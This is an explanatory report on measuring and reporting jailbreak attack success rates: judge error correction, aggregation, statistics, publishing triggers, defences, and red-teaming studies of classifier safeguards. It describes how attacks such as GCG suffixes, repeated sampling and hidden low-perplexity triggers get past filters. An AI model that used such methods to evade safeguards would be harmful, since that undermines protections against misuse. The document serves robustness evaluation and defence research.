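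The correction adds its own uncertainty. Suppose the 34% comes from 270 requests and the error rates come from 100 real successes and 100 real failures. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is then about 8% to 32%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the FPR, because at a true rate of 20% there are four times as many failures as successes for the judge to mislabel. Labelling 400 failures instead of 100 narrows the interval to about 11% to 29%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing the labelling effort between successes and failures.

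### Error rates for each model, with the trigger attached

A judge's published error rates may not apply to a new test. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that garbled suffixes may cause more false positives because they produce stranger responses. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request, with or without the trigger. If the judge's FPR is 5% on ordinary responses and 20% on triggered ones, the trigger will appear to have a ΔASR of 15 points. Testers therefore need to measure the judge's errors on both triggered and ordinary responses.

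Testers also need to check the judge's error rates on each target model. Two kinds of judge, for example, often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made this error with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still report different success rates when the true rates are the same. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both models, A and B, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It reports 46% for A and 60% for B because its true and false positive rates are 0.76 and 0.16 on A, and 0.9 and 0.3 on B.

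Applying A's error rates to both models makes the comparison worse. The estimate for A is correct at 50%, but the estimate for B becomes (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, so the false gap between the models grows from 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that shared error rates could reverse a comparison between two models. The study used exam questions, not jailbreaks. In one subject, the corrected estimate favoured the less accurate model with high confidence.

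### What a validation sample should contain

A validation sample is a set of responses that people label in order to measure the judge's errors. For each target model, it should contain:

- responses with and without a trigger, including responses to several different triggers
- responses that the judge counted as failures as well as those it counted as successes
- incoherent, off-topic and partly helpful responses, in roughly the proportions in which they occur
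- responses to requests from every topic in the test

Most attacks fail, so having people check only the responses that the judge marked as successes saves labelling, but it misses the harmful answers the judge overlooked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did this and corrected the ASR by multiplying it by the share of positive verdicts that were right. In the 1,000-response example, people would confirm 180 of the 340 flagged responses, giving a corrected rate of 18% and missing the 20 harmful responses (2%) among the 660 that nobody checked.

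Labelling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses causes a different error. Of 100 flagged responses, about 53 would be real successes, and of 100 unflagged ones, about 3. The false positive rate calculated directly from these 200 labels would be 47/144, or 33%, instead of the true 20%. To correct this, the tester has to weight each group by its share of all responses.

The labellers should see the original request and the full response but not the name of the model, the attack or the judge's verdict. At least two people should label each response independently, and the tester should report how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend protecting reviewers from unnecessary exposure to harmful content, and rerunning the judge on the same saved responses to see whether its verdicts change. They add that a judge's validation doesn't necessarily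 hold if the tester keeps the rubric but replaces the language model that applies it.

The labels should also match what the ASR counts. If a request counts as broken when any of 50 responses succeeds, a judge with an FPR of 1% on single responses would mark 39.5% of requests as broken even if every response were harmless, assuming its errors are independent.

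## How should results be reported and compared across models?

Even with a perfect judge, a difference between two attack success rates may not reflect a difference in robustness. Chouldechova and colleagues explain why by treating the ASR as an estimate. What a tester wants to know is the probability that an attack works on a request of a given kind, and the ASR approximates it from a limited sample. For a trigger $t$ added to a request $x$, that probability is

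$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, s(L(x, t);\, x) = 1 \,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of requests the attacker cares about, $L$ is the target model under stated conditions, and $s$ is the success criterion, which equals 1 when a response truly meets the definition of success. The tester uses a list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a judge in place of $s$. Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable and both estimates are accurate.

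Chouldechova and colleagues use the analogy of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures indisputably describe the patients in the trial. Inferring that the treatment would also help other patients requires a large enough sample of the right people. Calling the treatment better overall also requires assuming that three-year survival is the right measure, although side effects and cost may matter too.

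Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch like the one between two-year and three-year survival in a published comparison of GCG with Generation Exploitation. Huang and colleagues, who proposed Generation Exploitation in 2023, reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model writes. It generated 8 responses per request under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model selected the most promising of the 392. GCG generated one response per request, using the suffix it had reached after 500 steps.

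A model with only a 1% chance of complying on each attempt has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 independent attempts. A fairer comparison would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using suffixes from different steps of the same search. Without that, the 89% and 31% figures don't establish which attack is better.

Results can be comparable even when the procedures differ. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test of toxic speech in English and French needs one definition of toxic speech but different tools for each language. Similarly, a tester can use different triggers for each model to measure how vulnerable each one is to a trigger search of a given size.

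### Three ways to combine the same results

A test with several triggers needs an aggregation rule, which turns many outcomes into one rate. For example, a tester might try three triggers on the same 100 requests to two models, neither of which responds harmfully without a trigger. The first three rows show the number of harmful responses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger 1 | 60 | 20 |
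| Trigger 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Trigger 3 | 0 | 20 |
| **Mean over triggers** | 20% | 20% |
| **Most successful trigger** | 60% | 20% |
| **At least one trigger** | 60% | 20% to 60% |

The models tie on the mean, which estimates how well a trigger from a typical search works. The mean suits a threat model in which the attacker runs one search and uses whatever it finds.

The rate for the most successful trigger shows how much one string could do if someone found and shared it. Wallace and colleagues raised this concern when they pointed out that people can share a universal trigger. By this measure, model A is three times as vulnerable as model B.

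The any-trigger rate is the share of requests on which at least one trigger works. It suits an attacker who can try every trigger on every request and recognise when one has worked. For model A it is 60%, because the other two triggers add nothing. For model B it depends on how much the triggers' successes overlap. The rate is 20% if all three work on the same requests, about 49% (1 − 0.8³) if they succeed independently, and 60% if they work on entirely different requests. Testers can't calculate the overlap from the three success rates, so they have to save the outcome of each trigger on each request.

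A high any-trigger rate is not evidence of a universal trigger. Model B could reach 60% even if none of its triggers works on more than a fifth of the requests. Adding triggers can raise the any-trigger rate and the best-trigger rate but can't lower them, so a fair comparison needs the same number of triggers for each model. The 86.6% that Zou and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5, for example, is an any-trigger rate for four suffixes.

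Papers can use the same name for different rules, so the name alone doesn't show which of these rules a paper applied. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one study used "Top-1" to mean that at least one variant of an attack succeeded, while another used it to mean the success rate of the single best variant. Model B's "Top-1" score could therefore be 60% or 20%. It is safer to write the rule out in a sentence.

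Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, studied two families of jailbreaks that can run with many settings. In both, the best single setting failed on some requests where other settings succeeded. They warn that a developer who sees only the headline rate may patch the reported version of an attack and leave the others working. They recommend reporting how typical the headline rate is of all the versions tested and how many more requests the other versions succeed on. For triggers, the gap between the any-trigger rate and the best-trigger rate gives similar information. This gap is zero for model A and between 0 and 40 points for model B.

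### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

An attacker can also send the same prompt many times, because chat models usually vary their responses. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

Nguyen and colleagues note that if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ = 1%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% after 90 attempts, although no single attempt becomes more effective.

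The formula applies to one request at a time, and using an average success rate across requests can give a badly wrong answer. For example, attempts on a model might succeed 1% of the time on average. If every request has a 1% chance per attempt, 90 attempts on each will break about 60% of the requests. But if a tenth of the requests have a 10% chance and the rest have none, 90 attempts on each will break only about 10%.

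This explains why Chouldechova and colleagues saw the at-least-one rate rise with temperature while the single-response rate stayed about the same. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests but rose slightly above zero for others, so more requests could succeed with enough attempts.

To test the effect of repetition alone, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. In their main test, which used one response per request, this model had no successes without an attack according to any of the three judges. With 100 responses per request, 100% of requests had a success according to the phrase list, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the rubric.

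The 100% means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase, and some of the responses were incoherent. The 50% could also include errors, since false positives add up over 100 responses, but the informal estimate of 42% suggests that most of the successes counted by the rubric were real. A trigger that succeeded on half of these requests in 100 attempts each would have done no better than asking 100 times without it.

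Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which uses the same science-fiction template for every request, with a method that has the target model rewrite the request. Both sets of results use the rubric.

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original budgets | 32% (1 response) | 64% (5 searches of up to 5 revisions) |
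| Changed budgets | 66% (5 responses) | 16% (1 search of up to 5 revisions) |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. The experiment can't show how much of this change came from the number of responses, because the second version of rewriting also had one starting point instead of five. Equal numbers of responses don't mean equal computation, since rewriting needs extra calls to revise and assess each prompt. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment, so they don't claim another run would give the same gap.

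DeepInception's results also suggest that requests differed in difficulty. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of five attempts would have succeeded for about 85% of requests, not the observed 66%.

Testers can report success rates after, for example, 1, 10 and 100 attempts, both with and without a trigger, so that a ranking doesn't depend on one arbitrary limit. If the two success rates converge by 100 attempts, the trigger saves the attacker time but doesn't get answers that repeating the request without it couldn't.

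### Error bars and shared requests

A small test can fail to show whether even a large difference is real. In the comparison of judges on Vicuna, scoring with the rubric gave 17 successes in 50 with GCG and 12 in 50 without an attack. The 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a proportion, overlap, running from about 22% to 48% with GCG and from 14% to 37% without an attack.

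Looking at whether two intervals overlap isn't the best test, because both figures come from the same 50 requests. Some requests are easy with or without a trigger, and this shared difficulty shouldn't count as noise in the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each request first. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two outcomes on request $i$, and there are $n$ requests, the standard error of the average difference is

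$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d)}{n}}$$

Suppose two models get the same 200 requests with the same trigger. Model A responds harmfully to 80 and model B to 60, a difference of 10 points. If we ignore the pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 19 points. But suppose both models respond harmfully to 50 of the same requests, leaving 30 on which only A does and 10 on which only B does. The paired interval is then 4 to 16 points, which is narrower because the two models' results match on most requests.

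Even with a paired test, the Vicuna result would not be significant at the usual 5% level. A paired test uses only the requests whose outcome changed, and the best case for GCG is that it gained 5 successes and lost none. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of all five changes going the same way would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%. Any losses would weaken the evidence further.

Pairing also affects how to present a ranking. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that one error bar per model cannot, in general, support every comparison in a ranking, because the uncertainty depends on which two models are compared. A report should therefore give the difference and its interval for each pair that matters. With many models, some pairs will differ significantly by chance. The 13 models that Meade and colleagues tested form 78 pairs, so about four pairs would differ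 at the 5% level even if all 13 models were equally robust.

When a tester collects several responses to each request, Miller advises averaging them for each request before calculating the standard error, since responses to the same request aren't separate pieces of evidence. More responses reduce the noise from sampling but not the noise from testing a limited set of requests. In his example, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, going from one response to two cuts the variance by a third, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds.

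Miller also warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes what the test measures. In one of his examples, a model's average score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature 0 because the model always gives the more likely answer. Attack success rates can rise or fall at temperature 0 for the same reason, so the report should present them as results for that setting.

### Triggers are a sample too

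The paired interval above treats the trigger as fixed, which is right for comparing how two models respond to one particular string. Comparing how vulnerable they are to the triggers this kind of search finds requires an interval that also accounts for variation between runs, because another run would have produced different triggers.

Outcomes under the same trigger aren't independent, because a strong trigger tends to succeed on many requests and a weak one tends to fail on many. Miller describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one such test, DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when he grouped questions by passage instead of treating them as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the problem by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.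 The *evalci* library (2026) can group repeated responses to the same question, but according to its documentation paper, evaluation results still often appear without error bars.

Treating every request as an independent outcome can greatly understate the uncertainty in a trigger's success rate. When Meade and colleagues repeated the GCG search on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the triggers from three runs had an average success rate of 38.0% on 388 new requests, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points between runs. If the 1,164 outcomes were independent, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the 95% interval would be 35% to 41%. Calculated from the three runs instead, the standard error is 19.8/√3, or 11.4 points. With so few runs, the 95% interval extends about 49 points either way, so it includes every rate from 0% to about 87%.

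If a test uses $T$ triggers on the same $R$ requests, the variance of the overall rate is approximately

$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{TR}$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance between triggers, $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between requests and $\sigma_E^2$ is everything else. Only the first term matters much when triggers vary widely. Say that the average rate is 30% and the three variances are 400, 600 and 1,100 squared percentage points. Ten triggers on 270 requests then give a standard error of 6.5 points. Doubling the requests reduces it to 6.4 points, while doubling the triggers reduces it to 4.7.

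A tester can estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment:

1. Draw a new set of triggers at random from those tested, allowing repeats. Each trigger should come from a separate run, or else the tester should draw whole runs.
2. Draw a new set of requests in the same way.
3. Calculate the rate from the saved outcomes for those triggers and requests.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

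In the earlier example, the two models have the same mean, but drawing only triggers is enough to show that the evidence for it is very different. For model A, 30% of draws leave out the successful trigger and give a mean of 0%, while 26% include it at least twice and give a mean of 40% or 60%. Model B's mean stays at 20% in every draw.

If every model gets the same transferred triggers, each bootstrap draw should use the same triggers and requests for all models, so that the comparison stays paired. If each model has triggers from its own searches, the tester should draw triggers separately for each model but keep the requests shared. A bootstrap works poorly with only a few runs, so with three runs it is better to print all three results.

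### A reporting template

The main result should be a table of ΔASR with a row for each source of triggers and a column for each target model. An average over the whole table can hide the most important result. Across the 72 pairings of suffixes and datasets that Liu and colleagues tested on Jev, the success rate averaged 18%, but it was below 20% in 51 pairings and at least 50% in 11.

The table below uses invented results for the three-model comparison planned earlier. Each cell gives the mean ΔASR in percentage points, followed by the lowest and highest single-run results.

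| Source of triggers | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself (10 runs) | 41 (6 to 72) | 28 (0 to 61) | 12 (−1 to 39) |
| Model X (5 runs) | 24 (9 to 38) | 5 (0 to 11) | 8 (1 to 17) |
| Model Y (5 runs) | 10 (2 to 21) | 7 (−2 to 19) | 31 (14 to 52) |

The last row shows that the direct search on model C missed stronger triggers, so C is less robust than it appears in the first row, where it ranks as the most robust model. The table includes negative values to keep the averages accurate.

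Alongside this table, the report should include:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Definition of success | The threat model, the success criterion and the aggregation rule, each written out in full |
| Rates behind each ΔASR | The ASR with the trigger and the ASR without it |
| Differences between models | The paired difference and its interval, such as "A minus B: 13 points (95% interval −5 to 31)", and whether the tester resampled triggers as well as requests |
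| Every run | The result of each completed search, including those that found nothing |
| Topics | Results for each topic, with the number of requests and whether the search covered that topic |
| Budget | The computation per search, the number of triggers, and the number of responses per request |
| Judge | True and false positive rates for each target model, with and without a trigger |
| Versions and dates | The exact versions of the models, tokenisers and judge, and the dates of the search and the test |
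| Anything withheld | The number of triggers, requests and responses left out, the reason, and who can see them |

The attack success rates with and without the trigger matter because very different models can have the same ΔASR. A rise from 0% to 20% and a rise from 60% to 80% are both 20 points, but the second model was already unsafe without a trigger.

Results by topic help readers compare models within a topic, but they are poor evidence that a model is weaker on one topic than another. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing scores across topics to comparing scores on a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. A model may do worse on fraud than on hate speech only because the test includes more borderline requests about fraud.

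Overall averages also depend on how the report weights topics. The plan for the three models included 180 test requests from nine topics used in the search and 90 from three new ones. If a trigger worked on 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, its average success rate would be 30% over requests but 32.5% over topics. Either figure is acceptable if the report states which one it uses.

The saved records should be more detailed than the published tables. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries, and the scores used to decide when to stop a search. They also suggest keeping any judge output that the software couldn't interpret, since silently dropping those cases would change the success rate.

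### Should researchers publish the triggers?

The main reason to publish triggers is to let other people check the result. Releasing only the search code is less useful, because another run may find a much stronger or weaker trigger. Researchers also need the exact string to test whether a new model resists it.

Liu and colleagues told TypeSafe about their results before publication and sent it the suffixes, the exact inputs and Jev's responses so that it could replay each case. They plan to release the suffixes and code publicly. They argue that the risk is limited because the suffixes don't extract data or make the model write harmful text, and work only where an attacker can already add content.

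That argument is reasonable for a system that sorts news stories, but weaker where Jev acts as a safety check. In one of their own tests, a single added note made Jev label 9 of 30 records of unsafe actions by an AI agent as safe. Anyone who relied on Jev to catch such actions would be exposed until TypeSafe fixed the problem.

For chat models, the risk of publishing a trigger depends mostly on which model it works on. Withholding a trigger for an open model gives limited protection, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can search for another. Meade and colleagues have released the code, data and models needed to reproduce their study. Publishing a trigger that transfers to a closed commercial model is riskier, because outsiders can't run a gradient search on that model and might not have found the string themselves.

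Publishing triggers can also spoil later tests. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a developer that trains a new version of its system on a benchmark. The tester can then no longer use the benchmark to tell whether the new version is better than the old one, even by repeating the same steps. Published triggers could also enter training data, either deliberately or because a developer collected a web page that contained them. The model might then learn to refuse those strings while remaining just as vulnerable to new ones.

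A sensible compromise is to publish the method, the full results and any triggers that work only on retired models or low-risk classifiers. Triggers that still work on a deployed chat model should go to its developer first, then to researchers who need them for replication and agree not to pass them on. The tester should also keep some triggers entirely private for use on later versions of the model.

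To make withheld triggers checkable, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code calculated from the text. Nobody could feasibly recover a random 20-token string from its hash, but if the tester releases the string later, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the string is the one from the original test. A short trigger made of ordinary words would be easier to guess, so the tester should add random characters before calculating the hash and release them with the trigger.

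## Does a model that withstands the test count as robust?

A working trigger proves that the model has a weakness, and anyone with the string can check it, but a failed search shows only that the tester didn't find a working trigger with that method and budget.

Adding more test requests doesn't remove this asymmetry. If a trigger fails on all 270 requests in a test, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about 1.1%, but that limit applies only to that trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes, and a standard GCG search checks at most 256,000 of them. The search doesn't choose those suffixes at random, so the tester can't use them to estimate how many of the others would work.

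*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes cases in which existing text attacks failed but the researchers used brute force to find inputs that worked. They concluded that the failure of current attacks does not prove that a model would stay safe against an adversary.

### Explanations for a low success rate

A low attack success rate could mean the model is robust, but it could also have several other explanations. The table lists an observation that would support each one.

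| Explanation | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The search was too weak | The same kind of search finds working triggers when it runs for longer or with better settings |
| The gradients were misleading | Replacement tokens shortlisted by gradient do no better than random ones, and a search without gradients succeeds |
| The developer patched known triggers | Published triggers fail, but new ones from the same search work |
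| A filter blocked the input | The trigger fails on the full system but works on the model without the filter |
| The model is robust | The rate stays low without filters, with new triggers, and with several strong searches, some of which don't use gradients |

Weak searches are common, and GCG's limits account for part of the apparent robustness of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The gradient is a poor guide to which replacement tokens will improve a trigger when the loss is almost flat around the current trigger or changes erratically from one token to the next. Some defences make the loss behave this way without removing the weakness, so working triggers still exist but the gradient no longer helps find them. A tester can check for this by measuring the exact loss for 512 replacements shortlisted by the gradient and 512 chosen at random. If the shortlisted replacements are no better on average, the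 gradient isn't helping.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, describes a case of patching. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for attacks that work across many prohibited requests. The best attack succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, but after OpenAI added further safeguards, it succeeded on none. A tester who had only that attack would now see a perfect score, although OpenAI thinks some attacks of this kind probably exist for any model.

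Testers often can't switch off a commercial system's filter, but they can add the trigger to a harmless request, such as one for a cat's name. If the system answers the request alone but blocks it with the trigger attached, it is reacting to the trigger. To tell a general filter from a patch for particular strings, testers can repeat this with random tokens, which such a patch would be unlikely to block.

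No single observation establishes that a model is robust. The case for robustness gets stronger as testers rule out other explanations for a failed trigger search, and it also depends on showing that the search can succeed. Testers can check this by running the same search on a model with a known weakness, as a positive control. If the search finds nothing there either, its failure on the new model is little evidence of robustness.

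### Perplexity filters and adversarial training

A defender can catch gibberish triggers by looking for improbable text. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token based on the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If every token has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it is 10,000. The filter blocks any prompt above a chosen limit.

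Averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can hide a short trigger. A 100-token request with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000, has an overall perplexity of only about 56. A filter can avoid this by checking short stretches of text separately. The perplexity limit is still a compromise between catching triggers and accepting legitimate text, because code, rare languages and badly typed questions can also look improbable.

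*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reported that filters of this kind caught the GCG suffixes it tested. This protection doesn't extend to triggers made of ordinary words, such as those Arockiaraj and colleagues found for a sentiment classifier.

Adversarial training changes the model itself. The developer searches for triggers, trains the model to behave correctly when they are present, and then searches again. Ideally, the training would find weights $\theta$ that solve

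$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{t \in T} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, t)\big]$$

where $T$ is the set of allowed triggers and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model misbehaves on input $x$. In other words, the model should do as well as possible against the worst trigger. Nobody can find the worst of $10^{90}$ suffixes, so the developer uses the best one that a search returns. The model therefore learns to resist what that search tends to find.

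Mazeika and colleagues used adversarial training to defend a chat model against GCG suffixes. GCG then rarely worked on it, but attacks in which another language model wrote and revised ordinary prompts still often did. Testing with GCG alone would have made the model look much safer than it was. Arockiaraj and colleagues' sentiment classifier was also far from robust after adversarial training.

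A fixed set of triggers can't show that either defence is robust, because the searches that found those triggers weren't run against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing defences on old attack prompts, which worked on some earlier model when they were published. It reports that adaptive attacks, which take the particular defence into account, fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences.

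### Can red teamers find a universal jailbreak?

Developers and government institutes often test deployed systems by asking skilled people to break them. These red teamers usually try to find a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and obtains detailed, specific harmful information. The approach can be automated and, unlike a universal trigger, doesn't have to be a fixed string.

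Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to stop people without expertise from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They used two classifiers, one to check the user's input and one to check the output as the model writes it. They list GCG among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates, so a test with GCG suffixes might produce a very low success rate but give little evidence of robustness to other attacks.

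They recruited red teamers through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Of the 405 people invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Participants were given ten forbidden queries and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten. A language model graded each answer against a list of points that an unguarded model tended to cover. An answer counted only if it scored at least half as much as the average unguarded answer.

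None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten queries, and nine succeeded on more than six. No report succeeded on more than five when an answer had to match the unguarded model's level of detail. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Summaries of the study give the figure as "over 3,000 hours" because of the lower end of that interval.

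This is substantial evidence that the prototype was hard to break, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and few companies could sell a system like that. Sharma and colleagues also excluded a report that had seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, because a software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer as harmful. Excluding the report makes sense in a test of classifiers, but an attacker could exploit a failure in any part of the system.

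Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected to the all-or-nothing criterion. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the queries would also show worrying gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues justify the strict criterion by the kind of harm they want to prevent. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable help with most of them. In their simplified model, based on their most successful participant, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process has ten steps that all need detailed answers, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

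That calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, but over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest query in the test and only four on the hardest. An attacker whose plan needed only the easier answers would have a much better chance than 0.6%. The number of queries each report succeeded on is therefore more informative than the finding that none was universal.

### From one universal jailbreak to none

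In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by the same method. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours over a week trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

Anthropic judged that one of the four participants had used a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's method borderline, because they had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and adjust the prompt for some of the others. The remaining two methods didn't meet the contest's definition. All four methods worked for an attacker who only wanted the eight answers.

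The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could update them.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of the safeguard with a similar bounty programme and eight queries. They counted a jailbreak as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight queries that scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

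| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks for all eight queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

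Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its result is more useful than the prototype's. The separate classifiers, an updated form of the 2025 design, were set to refuse fewer than 0.1% of ordinary requests, and red teamers found four jailbreaks that got every query answered. The prototype's success may therefore have depended on its very high refusal rate.

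The two zeros in the table need qualifying. The zero for the two-stage system in the third row refers to answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's, while the 4 and the 1 refer to answers half as detailed. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that an automated attack had succeeded against classifiers of this kind.

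Cunningham and colleagues report 0.019 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries for the separate classifiers and 0.005 for the final version. That is nearly a fourfold improvement, but the final figure comes from a single vulnerability. If the two systems were equally vulnerable per query, there would still be about a 15% chance that the final version had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across both.

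### What hours to discovery measure

An attack success rate measures how often the tester's existing attacks work. The number of hours it takes to find a new attack is closer to what a developer wants to know about determined attackers.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In an automated test by Anthropic, 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time on a Claude model without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. If one more of those prompts had worked, the rate would have risen by 0.01 percentage points. But if that prompt contained a strategy that worked on every forbidden query, anyone who had it could have bypassed the safeguards whenever they wanted.

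Hours are hard to interpret because they can refer to one person's effort or everybody's. In the test of the final system, the person who found the only high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours, while all the participants together spent 1,736. The average time to discovery also leaves out everyone who gave up. Suppose one person succeeds after 30 hours and nine others stop after 100 hours each without finding a vulnerability. The average time to discovery is 30 hours, but the group spent 930 hours on one discovery.

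A test that finds nothing may also have been too short. If discoveries occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

The public challenge of 2025 produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the final system of 2026 were just as hard to break, the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours would be $e^{-1736/3700}$, or about 63%. The hours alone therefore don't show that the newer system is harder to break.

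This comparison is rough because a single discovery is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and the tests used different models, questions and rewards. An expert also gets more done in an hour than a beginner. The rate may not be constant either, since progress might speed up once somebody finds a promising approach.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI's results for OpenAI's models look much worse than Anthropic's bounty results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test.

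Over several rounds, UK AISI reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and OpenAI improved its safeguards. OpenAI states in its system card that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity "in all rounds thus far", often within hours. The jailbreaks did not seem to lower the model's scores on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

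These repeated successes are strong evidence that OpenAI's safeguards weren't robust to expert attackers with this much information. UK AISI could read the exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and it saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each message. Ordinary attackers would probably need longer because they have none of this information.

The results don't show that Anthropic's classifiers are better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's studies covered weapons rather than cybersecurity, and most of the participants were outsiders with less information about the system.

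The criteria for a universal jailbreak may differ too. For the private companies that tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI initially required a universal jailbreak to produce prohibited output on "multiple examples". By that standard, the study by Sharma and colleagues would probably have found nine universal jailbreaks instead of none, because nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten queries.

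### The dispute over a "narrow" jailbreak

In June 2026, the definition of a universal jailbreak became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Three days later, the government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

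Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government learned of their report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called this a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company defined a universal jailbreak as a method that very broadly bypasses the safeguards and unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities". It reported that no tester had found one in thousands of hours of red teaming, and argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model.

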